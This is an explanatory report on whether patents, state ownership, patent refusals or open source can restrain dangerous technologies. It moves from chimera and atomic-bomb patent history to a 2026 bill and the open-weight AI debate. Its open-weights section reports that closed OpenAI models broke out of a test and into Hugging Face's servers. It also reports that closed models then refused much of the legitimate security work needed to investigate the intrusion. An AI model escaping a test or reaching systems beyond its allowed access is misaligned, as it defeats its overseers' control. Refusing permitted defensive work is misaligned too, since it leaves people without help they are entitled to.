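One commenter was uncomfortable with creating harmful things to prevent harm, and compared it to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more transmissible or more deadly to study it. The poster conceded the point was a good one, but replied that somebody will probably invent a profitable technology anyway, whereas gain-of-function research would stop without grants.

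This reply is more convincing for an activist who works alone than for the nonprofit. A standing offer to buy profitable, harmful inventions would reward people for making more of them, including some that no company would have paid for. The nonprofit could reduce this problem by buying only patents that existed before it announced the scheme, but then it could not block anything patented later.

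Another commenter, who had once obtained a patent, thought activists could do this without carrying out dangerous research. American law doesn't require an inventor to build an invention, so activists could patent ideas "in a scattershot manner" and sue anyone who later made one work. But their patents would have to meet the same disclosure rule that Amgen's failed to meet. A patent that would hold up in court has to include working instructions, which could help someone misuse the technology. A vague patent would give little such help, but a court is more likely to strike it down.

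A commenter argued that if activists began to sue AI laboratories, the laboratories would build up defensive patents, as other large technology companies have, and would have to publish inventions that they now keep secret. This objection persuaded the poster not to try the strategy against AI, but the poster remained curious about using it in animal welfare, chemistry and public health.

The poster may have conceded too easily. Defensive patents wouldn't help against a nonprofit that makes no products, because it wouldn't be infringing any patents. Ordinary patent trolls are hard to deter for the same reason. A laboratory sued by the nonprofit would do better to challenge the patent's validity, or to prove that it had used the method commercially for at least a year before the filing, which is a defence under American law. The laboratory might have to reveal some secrets in court, but it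 would have little reason to publish hundreds of patents.

The same commenter also said that a patent troll would need a lot of money, preferably hundreds of millions of dollars, before it began to influence AI laboratories, though a lucky one could start with less and grow by winning some cases and settling others. The poster replied that philanthropists could pay. They would probably have to, because an activist trying to block the technology could not rely on settlements for money. Defendants who settle usually want a licence in return, which would let them keep using the technology.

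The commenter doubted that lawsuits would drive people out of the field, because programmers have complained about patent trolls since about 1980 and young people still want to work in technology. The commenter thought it better to lobby governments to nationalise their AI laboratories, since the state can imprison people for sharing secrets. The commenter expected either method to gain only a little time.

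### An application for part-human animals

The poster did a quick search for an inventor who had tried this and found none. The closest case began in the 1990s, when Jeremy Rifkin, an activist against biotechnology, called Stuart Newman, a cell biologist at New York Medical College. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Patently Provoking a Debate*, Rifkin challenged Newman to think of a new form of life that would be useful and patentable but would disgust the public. Newman came up with the "humouse", part human and part mouse. They later added combinations of humans with chimpanzees, baboons and other animals.

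Stuart Newman and Jeremy Rifkin filed a patent application on 18 December 1997. Weiss (1998), in *Rifkin Files Human-Chimp Chimaera Patent*, described the method. A scientist would mix cells from a human embryo with cells from an animal embryo, let them join into a single embryo, and transfer it to the womb of a woman or an animal. If it survived, it would grow into a chimera, an animal with cells from both species throughout its body. Biologists had already made "geeps" from goats and sheep in this way. Newman (2003), in *Averting the Clone Age*, noted that humans and chimpanzees are about as closely related as goats and sheep. Patent law required a use for the invention, so the two men proposed testing drugs on the chimeras and taking organs from them for transplant, although neither intended to make one.

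They expected to gain from either decision. If the patent office granted the patent, they would use it to stop anyone else from commercialising the method. Newman told Bearden in *Extended Interview* that he would have refused to license it. If the office rejected the application, they hoped the rejection would set a precedent that kept others from patenting similar creatures and profiting from them.

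A rejection would also let them go to court. Rifkin told the Los Angeles Times that outsiders could not sue the patent office over its policy, and that "the only way to be a player is to apply for a patent." He had opposed patents on living things since 1980, when the Supreme Court allowed one on a bacterium that digested oil.

Patent commissioner Bruce Lehman publicly rejected the idea as soon as the application became known in April 1998, and promised that there would be "no patents on monsters". According to *Gods and Monsters* (Dowie, 2004), this shocked patent lawyers because the patent office was supposed to stay silent about undecided applications. Lehman relied on a remark in an 1817 court case that an invention must not injure good morals. *Splicing Morality and Patent Law* (Ho, 2000) found that no court had applied that doctrine since 1977, when the office's appeal board held that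 an inventor could patent a gambling machine.

The examiners used other grounds. In June 1999 they objected that the invention "embraces a human being", as quoted in BioCentury's *PTO turns down Rifkin gambit* (1999). They also found technical faults, including an inadequate description. Another examiner later cited the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, because the owner of a patented person could in theory stop anyone else from employing that person. The same examiner admitted in August 2000 that neither Congress nor the courts had given clear guidance.

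The office issued its final rejection, and Newman and Rifkin had until 11 February 2005 to appeal. Weiss reported in *U.S. Denies Patent for a Too-Human Hybrid* (2005) that they let the date pass and declared victory.

Crouch pointed out on the patent-law blog Patently-O that they had set no legal precedent. The examiner had written that the office decides each application on its own record, and by not appealing they had given up the court ruling they wanted. Congress did more for their cause when it barred the patent office in 2004 from spending money to issue patents on human organisms. It made the ban permanent in 2011, although the ban largely confirmed what the office was already doing. The USPTO now tells examiners to reject any claim "directed to or encompassing a human organism". Newman believed that the application had educated the public, and counted about 50 law review articles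 that discussed it.

### Effects on chimera research

A ban on patenting chimeras doesn't forbid anyone to make them. Weiss reported Newman and Rifkin's argument that rejecting the patent would effectively achieve the same thing as granting it. That would be true only if nobody would do the work without hope of a patent. Newman wrote in 2003 that a decision on patentability would not determine whether producing chimeras was legal. In the United States, it was legal with private money. The Independent reported in 1998 that making such a creature would be illegal in Britain whether or not the patent was granted.

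Researchers pursued human-animal chimeras while the patent office was still considering the application. Newman recounts that in November 2002 biologists met in New York to discuss a proposal to inject human embryonic stem cells into mouse embryos, one of the things he had tried to patent. He told Donnelly (2005), in *The Peril and Promise of Mix and Match Biotech*, that by 2005 several laboratories were using chimeric embryos to study human stem cells.

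The lack of patents may have discouraged some companies. Biotechnology executives said that they would not invest without patents on altered animals and other living things. *Ethical Concerns Block Patents of Useful Embryonic Advances* (Regelado and Louis, 2001) reported that the rule against owning humans had complicated claims by two American companies, Geron and Advanced Cell Technology. But it also reported that US applications on cloning and embryonic stem cells had risen 300% in a year, so companies still found plenty of related work to patent. Refusing patents also removes a restraint. *A Natural Experiment on Innovation Without Patents* (Torrance, 2015) treated the 2011 ban as a chance to study how inventors work without the protections or constraints of patents.

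Public funding rules had a clearer effect. In September 2015, NIH stopped supporting research that put human stem cells into early animal embryos. Some American centres kept trying to grow human tissue in pigs and sheep without NIH money, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Human tissue being grown in pigs despite government funding ban* (2016). In August 2016, NIH announced a plan to lift the moratorium, as MIT Technology Review's *NIH Plans to Lift Funding Ban on Human-Animal Hybrids* (2016) reported. Yet federally funded work on growing human organs in pigs was still blocked after October 2025, according to VICE's *How Fear of Humanized Pigs Stalled One of Medicine's Boldest Ideas*. The moratorium also did not apply abroad. An American and Chinese team made human-monkey chimeras in China, according to CMDA, a Christian medical association critical of such work.

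A granted patent might have stopped the private projects that the NIH moratorium did not cover. If its term had run from the 1997 filing, it would have lasted until December 2017. Newman could then have sued the centres that were putting human cells into pig embryos in 2016, provided the patent's claims had stayed broad. He told Bearden that he probably could not have restricted some scientific uses, but *Madey* had given him more power over American universities than he seems to have realised. The patent would not have let him stop a laboratory in China, and it would have expired while researchers were still trying to make the method work.

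### How much delay a patent could buy

Suppose an activist files a US patent application in January 2027 on a dangerous method that others would have discovered in January 2030. The patent office publishes the application 18 months later, in July 2028, and grants the patent before 2030. The patent expires in January 2047.

| What a developer does | When it has the method or a substitute | Compared with January 2030 |
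|---|---|---|
| Obeys the patent and finds no design-around | January 2047 | 17 years later |
| Obeys the patent and designs around it two years after publication | July 2030 | 6 months later |
| Ignores the patent and follows the published instructions | July 2028 | 18 months earlier |

For developers who obey the patent, the delay in years is the smaller of 20 and 1.5 + *d*, minus *L*. Here *d* is the number of years they need after publication to find a design-around, and *L* is the activist's lead, the number of years between the filing and when others would have made the discovery. In the example *L* is 3. If *d* is 2, the delay is half a year. If *d* is 1, the result is negative, and even law-abiding developers have a substitute six months earlier than if the activist had done nothing. Economists have found that the effects of patents on later research differ by field, so an activist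 could not safely assume a large *d*.

A short lead is better for the activist. If others would have found the method in January 2028, *L* is 1, and a design-around that takes two years means a delay of two and a half years. Publication comes too late to help infringers. However, an invention that several groups are about to make is more likely to look obvious to an examiner, and one of those groups may file first. A very long lead defeats the purpose. If nobody else would have found the method until 2050, the patent would expire three years before that, and anyone could then use the published instructions.

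The activist can avoid early publication by promising not to file abroad. If the office then granted the patent in January 2030, publishing it for the first time, infringers would get no head start, and a design-around that took two years would not be ready until January 2032. However, developers in every other country could use the method freely.

The 17-year figure also holds only if the owner wins an injunction against every infringer. If judges award only royalties, developers can use the method from 2030 by paying them, so the patent makes the method more expensive without blocking it.

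An activist's patent can still reduce danger when companies design around it, if the substitute is less dangerous than the original. In October 2025, surgeons in New York transplanted a kidney from a gene-edited pig in the first clinical trial of its kind. The edits were meant to reduce rejection, and the pig contained no human cells. A patent on chimeras that pushed companies towards such pigs would have achieved much of what Newman wanted, even if it delayed nobody's transplant.

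The kind of harm also matters. Battery cages do more harm the more farms use them, so a patent that most farms obeyed would have spared many hens even if a few farms cheated. With a gene drive, one careless laboratory might be enough to cause the harm, and giving that laboratory the instructions 18 months early could do more damage than 17 years of obedience by everyone else would prevent.

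## The view that governments should own or refuse patents on dangerous inventions

Private patent owners do not answer to voters, and they depend on judges to enforce their choices. Some people would rather have the state control dangerous inventions through the patent system. The state can own the patents, decide who uses the inventions, and sue anyone who uses them without permission. Or it can refuse to grant patents, which leaves nobody with the right to sue, and hope that the loss of profit discourages the work. The United States tried both with the atomic bomb. It collected the patents in secret during the Second World War, and in 1946 Congress abolished patents on atomic weapons.

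### Szilard's secret patent

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany when Hitler took power, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A neutron, a particle from an atom's nucleus, would strike an atom and make it release two neutrons. Each of those would strike another atom, so the number would double at every step and pass a trillion after 40 steps. Szilard applied for a British patent in 1934. The patent office granted it in 1936 and the government kept it secret until 1949, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*.

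Popular accounts often call this the patent on the atomic bomb, which Wellerstein considers wrong. Szilard did not know about fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus, because nobody discovered it until late 1938. His patent depended on finding a nuclear process that began with one neutron and released more than one. Such a process could sustain a chain reaction that would release energy and create radioactive elements. The patent agents A.A. Thornton & Co. (1949) noted that his first provisional specification did not state that any particular element would become radioactive when bombarded as he proposed. Szilard wanted to begin his experiments with iridium, which is far from uranium in the periodic table, and some of his reactions relied on pairs of neutrons staying together, which they do not do.

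Szilard asked for the secrecy himself, under a 1907 British law that let inventors assign weapons patents to the Crown and have them kept from the public. Wellerstein explained in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that Szilard was trying to get officials' attention. Security staff and technical experts had to see any military patent, and Szilard hoped they would pay for experiments, but they did not. Wellerstein says Szilard "didn't think a patent would stop the Germans at all".

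Szilard did not want to profit from the patents he applied for in 1934. He wrote to a fellow physicist that he had never regarded them as his own property, and suggested some kind of disinterested control in which James Chadwick, Frédéric Joliot, Enrico Fermi and others would decide what to do. By 1938 he had almost given up on the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. He wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December to withdraw the secret patent, then heard about fission and sent a telegram in January to cancel the letter. Wellerstein thinks the patent did little except keep Szilard thinking about chain reactions, so that he understood what fission meant sooner than almost anyone else.

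### The Manhattan Project's patent monopoly

In 1939, French physicists who had taken refuge in Britain filed patent applications there on a nuclear reactor. A similar application in the United States prompted Vannevar Bush, who came to run the government's wartime research office, to set up a programme of patent censorship. He then tried to acquire every patent in the field. According to *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti, 2006), Bush's office adopted a policy in 1942 that let the government decide who would own any invention made under an atomic contract. Companies such as General Electric, Westinghouse and Du Pont accepted the policy.

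The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, opened a patent office inside its Los Alamos laboratory in July 1943. Scientists had to record their discoveries in workbooks. Patent officers reviewed these, wrote up whatever looked patentable and had the inventors sign their rights over to the government for a symbolic dollar. The physicist Philip Morrison told Wellerstein that he never got his dollar, according to the American radio network NPR in *The Rush to Patent the Atomic Bomb* (2008). Lawyers filed the applications with the US patent office, which stamped them secret and locked them in a vault without examining them. Before leaving Los Alamos, scientists had to declare to the patent officers that they had no unrecorded inventions.

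By January 1947, when a civilian agency took over, the programme had registered more than 5,600 inventions and produced about 2,100 secret patent applications. Wellerstein reports that they fell into 493 subject classes, "from the raw ore as mined to the atomic bomb".

After the bombing of Hiroshima, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told the public that officials had moved early to control patents so that the weapon would not reach the enemy. Picker (2014), a law professor at the University of Chicago, found this explanation "almost otherworldly" because a country at war with the United States would hardly have respected its patents. Picker agrees with Wellerstein that the government wanted to control atomic energy after the war.

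The monopoly was therefore meant mostly to restrain Americans and their allies. Szilard had tried to use his rights in the first reactors to gain more say over how the army ran the project. General Leslie Groves, who led the project, told him to sign the rights over or leave, and Szilard signed. The government did not want its contractors to have that kind of influence either, and it worried about inventors outside the project. Robert Lavender, the navy captain in charge of the patents, told a Senate committee in 1946 that he had expected a rush of applications as soon as the bomb went off. The first to file had an advantage if two people claimed the same invention, so he had applied for a patent on the bomb itself.

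The senators were more worried about security than about rival claims. Groves had divided the bomb's secrets among separate groups and hidden them behind code names, but a patent application had to explain an invention in words any engineer could follow. Lavender assured the committee that his applications were in separate safes. An outsider could also have learned that a subject mattered to the government by applying for a patent and receiving a secrecy notice, though apparently no spy tried this.

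The monopoly was also incomplete, because some of the basic inventions were older than the project. In 1934, Fermi and his colleagues in Rome had found that paraffin slows neutrons and makes them more effective, and the first reactors used this principle. The US patent office granted their patent in the ordinary way in July 1940, and that December the *New York Times* mentioned that the method had released energy from uranium. The government used the method throughout the war without paying, then bought the patent in 1953 for $300,000. Glenn Seaborg's team at Berkeley had done its main work on plutonium before signing a government contract, and the inventors, the university and Bush all wanted the patents. That dispute lasted about ten years and ended with an award of $100,000 to each inventor.

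Officials began to release the secret applications in large numbers after Congress changed the law in 1954, and the patent office has since granted at least 500 of them. One application, for a way to measure fluorine gas damage to nickel, was filed in September 1945 and granted in July 2004, after its inventor had died.

Wellerstein told NPR that, as far as he could tell, the patents had basically no effect on the course of history. His article *Patenting the bomb* (2008) describes the programme as an improvised attempt at legal control that now seems inadequate and perhaps unnecessary, though it made more sense when almost no law applied to the bomb. The programme did achieve the narrow aim that Lavender described, since no scientist or company gained a private claim over the weapon. It could not stop the Soviet Union, where American patents did not apply, from testing a bomb in 1949 with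 help from spies.

### The Atomic Energy Acts

For peacetime, Congress replaced ownership with something more drastic. James Newman had been counsel to the Senate committee that wrote the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Newman and Miller, in *Patents and Atomic Energy* (1947), explained that the Act treated inventions differently according to their use:

- **Bombs and their fuel.** Nobody could patent an invention useful only for making fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium in a bomb) or for using it in a weapon. Congress revoked existing patents of this kind and promised compensation. Inventors had 60 days to report such inventions to the new Atomic Energy Commission.
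- **Inventions that also had other uses.** The owner of a patent on a vacuum pump kept it, but could not enforce it against anyone using the pump to make fissionable material for the Commission.
- **Research.** A patent gave no rights against nuclear research. A laboratory could build its own copy of a patented cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, though a company could not sell copies to laboratories.
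- **Civilian atomic energy.** Inventors could get patents, but the Commission could declare a patent "affected with the public interest". Any company with a Commission licence could then use the invention for a reasonable royalty, and no court could order it to stop.

These rules met fierce opposition in the House of Representatives. A former assistant patent commissioner told one committee that they were copied from the Soviet constitution. At one point the House adopted a substitute with no secrecy for atomic patents, although it also voted for the death penalty for leaking atomic secrets.

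Newman and Miller thought Congress had little choice but to take weapons out of the patent system and reward their inventors in some other way. A patent requires publication, and they considered permanently secret patents absurd because no court could sensibly hear a lawsuit over one.

They also warned against overstating the ban's importance. Under other parts of the Act, an inventor could not manufacture a weapon component without the Commission's permission, and the government was the only lawful customer. With compensation also available, losing the patent had "little more than semantic significance". Congress was controlling atomic weapons by forbidding people to make them. If it had only refused patents, any company able to obtain uranium could have started making them.

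In 1954, Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and narrowed the patent ban to inventions useful only in atomic weapons. It kept compulsory licences for civilian inventions, at first only for patents filed over the next five years. The weapons ban remains in force. In the abstract of a 2010 lecture, Wellerstein traces it to the wartime programme's idea of total government control, which Congress took a step further. He also writes that, contrary to what people sometimes suppose, the ban has nothing to do with the morality of the bomb.

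The word "only" left a gap that the government's own lawyers used. In 1967 they obtained a patent on a pressure-sensitive switch for "airborne ordnance devices". The switch had armed the first atomic bombs as they fell, and Wellerstein recognised the bombs' wiring in the drawings. Another patent, from 1976, covers a switch that closes many circuits within a tiny fraction of a second. Donald Hornig had invented it to set off the 32 explosive charges around a plutonium core at the same moment. Both patents describe general uses and don't mention atomic bombs. Applicants could avoid a ban on patenting some other dangerous use by writing their applications in the same way. Congress could close the gap by excluding everything that might be useful in a weapon, but that would also exclude ordinary equipment such as vacuum pumps and stepladders.

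### Refusals on moral grounds

Under Article 53(a) of the European Patent Convention, the European Patent Office (EPO) must refuse a patent if the commercial exploitation of the invention would be contrary to morality or "ordre public", a French legal term for public safety and the basic order of society. Examiners have to decide whether selling or using the invention would violate widely accepted standards. A ban on the invention in some country is not enough by itself to justify refusal.

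The EPO expects to use this rule rarely. Its guidelines for examiners give anti-personnel mines as an obvious case. They also discuss a method of breaking open locked safes, which a burglar could use for theft and a locksmith in an emergency. An applicant can patent that method, because one acceptable use is enough. Like the safe-breaking method, most of the techniques in this debate have both harmful and acceptable uses. Gene editing can cure a disease or make a microbe more dangerous, and a gene drive might get rid of malaria.

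In a 1998 directive that the EPO also follows, the European Union added a list of biotechnology inventions that cannot be patented. The list covers cloning humans, changing the human germline, using human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes, and modifying animals in ways likely to make them suffer without substantial medical benefit. The EPO had already weighed suffering against benefit in the early 1990s. It granted Harvard a patent on a mouse engineered to develop cancer, but objected to the drug company Upjohn's application for a mouse engineered for baldness research.

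The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, limits a country's power to refuse patents on dangerous inventions. Members must generally offer patents in every field of technology, but Article 27.2 allows an exception for inventions whose commercial exploitation a country needs to prevent in order to protect ordre public or morality, including human, animal or plant life and the environment. Lawyers disagree about whether the country must also ban the product to use this exception. But a government that refuses a patent while letting anyone sell the invention will struggle to argue that it needed to prevent sales. The exception was evidently meant to accompany some other restriction on the invention.

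The exception is optional, and the United States has no general rule of this kind. The 1817 remark about good morals, which the patent commissioner used against the human-animal chimera, has lost nearly all its legal force. In *Juicy Whip v. Orange Bang* (1999), the Federal Circuit allowed a patent on a drinks dispenser designed to make customers think their drink came from a display bowl. The judges saw no reason to refuse a patent just because an invention could fool people, and left consumer protection to other agencies. An American patent examiner can therefore refuse a patent on an invention for being too dangerous only under an act of Congress, such as the ones on atomic weapons and human organisms.

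### When refusing a patent reduces development

Refusing a patent, for any reason, does not prohibit anyone from using the invention. The Supreme Court made a similar point in 1980, in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, when it allowed the patent on the oil-digesting bacterium. Critics had warned the justices about the dangers of genetic engineering. Chief Justice Burger replied that a ruling on patents would not stop scientists from exploring the unknown "any more than Canute could command the tides", though it could speed research up by offering a reward or slow it down by removing one.

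Slowing research could still be worthwhile, so it matters when the lost reward would lead a developer to drop a project. Suppose a company must spend *C* to develop an invention and expects to earn *P* with a patent and a smaller amount, *N*, without one. If the company cares only about money, refusing the patent stops the project only when *C* is between *N* and *P*. In the table, *C* is $100 million and *P* is $300 million, so the company would go ahead if it expected a patent.

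| Situation without a patent | Expected earnings | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can copy the product at once | $40 million | The company drops the project |
| The company can keep its method secret for years | $150 million | It goes ahead |
| A government pays the costs and a $20 million fee | $120 million | It goes ahead |
| The company has already spent the $100 million | $40 million | It sells the product, and so do its rivals |

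New drugs are the best example of the first situation. They cost a great deal to develop and test, and other manufacturers can copy most of them cheaply. A government could do a lot to discourage companies from developing a more addictive stimulant, for example, by announcing early that it would grant no patents on one. A factory process that outsiders can't observe is more like the second situation, and weapons work is usually like the third. Refusing patents also does not deter an academic who wants to be first, or a terrorist.

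In the last situation, refusing a patent is harmful. The invention already exists, so refusal can't discourage investment in it. Without a patent, competition lowers the price and more people buy the product. If the battery cage had been unpatentable, farms would have bought their cages for less.

Patent offices are often in this last situation because inventors apply after they have worked out the invention. The office has usually published the application by the time it refuses it. A general exclusion that companies know about in advance avoids this problem. However, a company that still wants to go ahead will have no reason to apply, so it will keep its method secret and the government will lose the chance to read about it early.

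A government that refuses a patent also removes only part of the reward for inventing. The EU's highest court ruled in 2011, in *Brüstle v. Greenpeace*, that nobody could patent an invention that required the destruction of human embryos. Research on embryonic stem cells stayed legal in several member states, and the EU kept funding some of it. A European company could still apply for patents in the United States and plan its investment around American sales.

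Refusing patents can even weaken an existing safeguard. The Broad Institute owns patents on CRISPR tools, so it can forbid a seed company to use them to build gene drives. If governments had refused patents on CRISPR, anyone could use it without accepting such conditions. Refusing patents only on a harmful use, such as editing embryos, weakens the safeguard less, because the Broad's patents on the basic method would still apply to a company that edited embryos.

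Public ownership doesn't have this drawback, because the government keeps the right to sue. But a government with the political support to block everyone from using an invention could ban it instead. A ban doesn't require a published description, doesn't expire after 20 years, and can be enforced with prison sentences. Ownership is more useful before legislators have acted, as between 1942 and 1946, or when the danger is that a private owner will use the patent to extort the public.

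### Parthasarathy's plan for gene editing

Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, made the fullest recent case for using patents in this way. She noted in *Use the patent system to regulate gene editing* (2018) that the United States had no law against editing human embryos in a privately funded laboratory. Congress had only stopped the Food and Drug Administration from approving clinical trials that would use edited embryos. American rules on engineered plants and animals covered immediate risks but ignored wider social and ecological effects. She expected new laws to take a long time, if they came at all.

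Parthasarathy wanted Congress to authorise a working group from the environment, commerce and health agencies and the Government Accountability Office, which had experience in assessing technology. The group would set up an advisory committee of scientists, doctors, ethicists, historians, lawyers and company representatives. The committee would consult the public at every step and sort gene-editing inventions into categories. For example, it might deny patents on editing human embryos but allow a patent on correcting a mutation that causes heart failure. It would also identify inventions important enough for the government to watch. If the owner of one of these charged too much, officials could force the owner to license it to others. The European Patent Office would convene a similar committee.

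One of her two main reasons for working through patents was that inventors usually apply for a patent before they ask a regulator to approve a product, so patent offices see new technology early. The other was that a public committee would have more legitimacy than the Broad Institute or Kevin Esvelt, who were writing their own rules. Her plan would also cover every use of gene editing, while private licences cover only what their owners choose to restrict.

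The precedents in her article are weaker than the rest of it. She modelled the categories on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, though Congress had created most of them in 1946. She wrote that Congress meant the categories to make private atomic bombs less likely, but Newman and Miller's account suggests that the rest of the Act would have prevented private bombs just as well without patent rules. Parthasarathy also recalled that France, Switzerland and Italy limited or banned patents on foods and medicines in the nineteenth century. They did so to make those products easier to get, and refusing patents on a dangerous product could have the same effect.

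Parthasarathy conceded that some developers might create and use an objectionable technology without a patent, and she presented patent law as one form of regulation among many. In November 2018, within weeks of her article, He Jiankui announced the birth of the edited twins. China's patent examiners already had instructions to refuse patents on methods of changing the human germline, but the lack of a patent did not deter He, who could have become famous for the work.

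The plan might do more to influence companies, which need patents to attract investors. But a committee would have to judge an invention before anyone knew what it would lead to, and the treaty rules would make it difficult to refuse a patent on something that remained legal to sell. Forced licensing makes sense for a treatment that costs too much, but it would increase the number of people using a risky technique. A committee that could both refuse patents and force licensing would have to decide each time whether it wanted more or fewer people to use an invention. It would have the least evidence at the early stage, when Parthasarathy sees an advantage in acting.

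### The 2026 bill on Chinese-held patents

In June 2026, Republican Representative Scott Fitzgerald, with fellow Republicans John Moolenaar and Darrell Issa, introduced a House bill to deny patents based on who would own them. A first version dates from 2023. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act of 2026* (2026) would bar the patent office from granting a patent to any company on any of three federal lists: a Treasury list of Chinese companies with military ties, a Defense Department list of Chinese military companies, and a list of makers of telecommunications equipment that the Federal Communications Commission considers a security risk. The ban would also cover these companies' subsidiaries and affiliates.

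These companies' existing patents would become unenforceable. The companies could still own them and file new applications, which the patent office would still examine. The President could exempt a company for up to 180 days at a time after reporting to Congress. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act of 2026 (H.R. 9142)*, lists drones, semiconductors and artificial intelligence among the industries the bill would affect, and says it is before the House Judiciary Committee.

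The bill's sponsors are mainly concerned about money and lawsuits. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Fitzgerald, and Issa Introduce Legislation to Prohibit Adversarial Chinese Patents* (2026), the telecommunications company Huawei received the fourth-largest number of US patents in 2025, although the US government bans its equipment from American networks. Huawei earned more than $630 million from patent licences that year, and it can sue American companies that use its inventions without a licence. Fitzgerald said the bill would stop hostile companies from using the patent system "to gain economic leverage".

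*Congress floats crackdown on US patents for some Chinese companies* (MLex, October 2026) reports stakeholders' view that such a law could strengthen American licensees' bargaining position. An American manufacturer would also no longer have to fear that a court might halt its products because of a Huawei patent.

Huawei could keep using its inventions without enforceable patents on them, so the bill would not take any capability away from it. Huawei's American competitors could use its patented methods in the United States without paying, which would spread the technology further at first. The bill could also slow Huawei's research by reducing its income, but probably not by much. Only part of the $630 million can depend on American patents, and even the whole sum is small next to the roughly $25 billion that Huawei spent on research and development in 2024.

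Opponents fear that foreign governments might retaliate against American inventors. Frank Cullen, who heads the Council for Innovation Promotion, a group that campaigns for strong patents, raised this concern in IPWatchdog's *Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act Would Limit Patent Rights of National Security-Designated Entities* (2026) and said the bill may also conflict with US treaty obligations. TRIPS generally forbids members to treat foreign applicants worse than their own, though it has an exception for essential security interests in a few situations, including war and other emergencies. If China retaliated by refusing to enforce American patents, Chinese companies on the three lists could follow the published instructions and use the patented inventions in China without paying.

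## The view that open source is safer than exclusive control

Ethical licences, blocking patents and government ownership all depend on someone with the power to refuse permission. Supporters of open source think a dangerous technology is safer when nobody has that power. They argue that outsiders can find and repair flaws in an open technology, that defenders get the same tools as attackers, and that power does not become concentrated in a few firms. They also say that restrictions don't stop people who ignore them. Their oldest evidence comes from ordinary software, but by 2026 they were arguing mostly about AI models.

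### Outside scrutiny

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins to a test computer were taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, an open-source compression program that most versions of Linux include, and found that a contributor had hidden a back door in it. Because the program was open source, Freund could examine it himself and show others what was wrong. Linux distributors withdrew the affected versions within days, before most users had installed them. If a company had kept the program closed, he could have done little more than report the slow logins and wait for the company to investigate.

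The same openness had helped the attacker, who spent about two years winning the trust of the volunteer in charge of the program. Also, even when anyone is free to inspect code, it may be that no one does. A flaw called Heartbleed was in OpenSSL, which encrypted much of the web's traffic, for two years before researchers reported it in 2014.

Weights are harder to inspect than code. A programmer who finds a faulty line can often correct it, but nobody can read a trillion numbers and see which are wrong. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that looking for a model's faults takes a lot of time and money, that the fixes are often neither simple nor easy to apply, and that a developer who publishes a corrected version can't make anyone switch to it. Still, outsiders have learned things from open weights that they could not have learned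 from a chat window. According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a post by Thinking Machines, an American developer of open-weight models, researchers understand how easily users can defeat a model's refusals only because they could study such weights directly.

### Equal tools for defenders

In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter published on 24 July 2026, technology companies made the case for open models. They argued that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to "detect, simulate, and respond to emerging threats". They also warned that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

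An incident that month helped their case. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) recounts how closed OpenAI models broke out of a test and got into the servers of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. According to Brookings, closed models then refused much of the work Hugging Face needed to investigate the intrusion. A request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out, and the provider of a closed model has to guess which it is. A security team with its own copy of an open-weight model can decide for itself what to use it for, but so can a criminal gang.

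### Dependence on a few providers

A customer who rents access to a closed model can lose it. The US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then lifted the restrictions on 30 June 2026 after repeated changes of policy, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A downloaded model keeps working whatever the department decides. American companies also depend heavily on three providers, which account for about 88% of their use of AI through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). That article's author works for Reflection, a developer that signed the letter.

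Free weights can create dependence too. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma 2026) compares Chinese AI companies to Huawei in telecommunications, because the AI companies give away the weights and sell the products and services around them. A customer can keep an open model forever, but needs a developer with enormous computing resources to supply the next one. Openness protects customers against losing a model they already use, but does much less to spread the power to build a new one.

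### Why open-source programmers fear patents

Most open-source programmers regard software patents as a danger to their work. Someone who writes every line of a program alone can still infringe a patent they have never heard of, because American law generally doesn't excuse independent invention. A patent owner can search published source code for infringements but can't see the code a closed competitor keeps private. A project that lets anyone copy its program for free also can't pay a royalty on each copy, so one successful patent claim could force it to stop distributing the program.

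In 2019, Rothschild Patent Imaging sued the GNOME Foundation, a charity that supports a free desktop for Linux, for patent infringement over a photo organiser that GNOME gave away. The foundation asked the public for money and fought the case. In a 2020 settlement, the company promised not to use its patents against GNOME or any other software under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. Two years later, the patent office cancelled the patent's claims after an open-source lawyer asked for a new examination.

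Open-source licences offer some protection against patent claims. Version 3 of the GNU General Public License has a patent grant and a retaliation clause similar to those in the Apache licence. Version 2, which still covers the core of Linux, also deals with outsiders' patents. If a company settles with a patent owner on terms that would stop its customers from freely passing the program on, the company must stop distributing the program too. It therefore gains little from a settlement that protects only itself.

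Retaliation clauses don't deter a patent troll, which may not use the software. Companies have responded with shared defences. Since 2005, members of the Open Invention Network have licensed their Linux-related patents to one another without charge. Microsoft joined in 2018, when it owned more than 60,000 patents. Members of the LOT Network, founded in 2014, agree that if one of them sells a patent to a troll, the others automatically get a licence to it. Programmers can also search old code for proof that somebody published an invention before the patent's filing date. CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source cloud software, has described corporate contributors as a possible "secret weapon" against trolls.

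These defences apply whatever a program is for, so each one that succeeds makes ethical licensing of software a little harder. Rothschild's promise protects a harmful open-source program as well as a photo organiser, and members of the Open Invention Network can't use their Linux patents to impose safety conditions on each other.

### OpenAI's patent pledge

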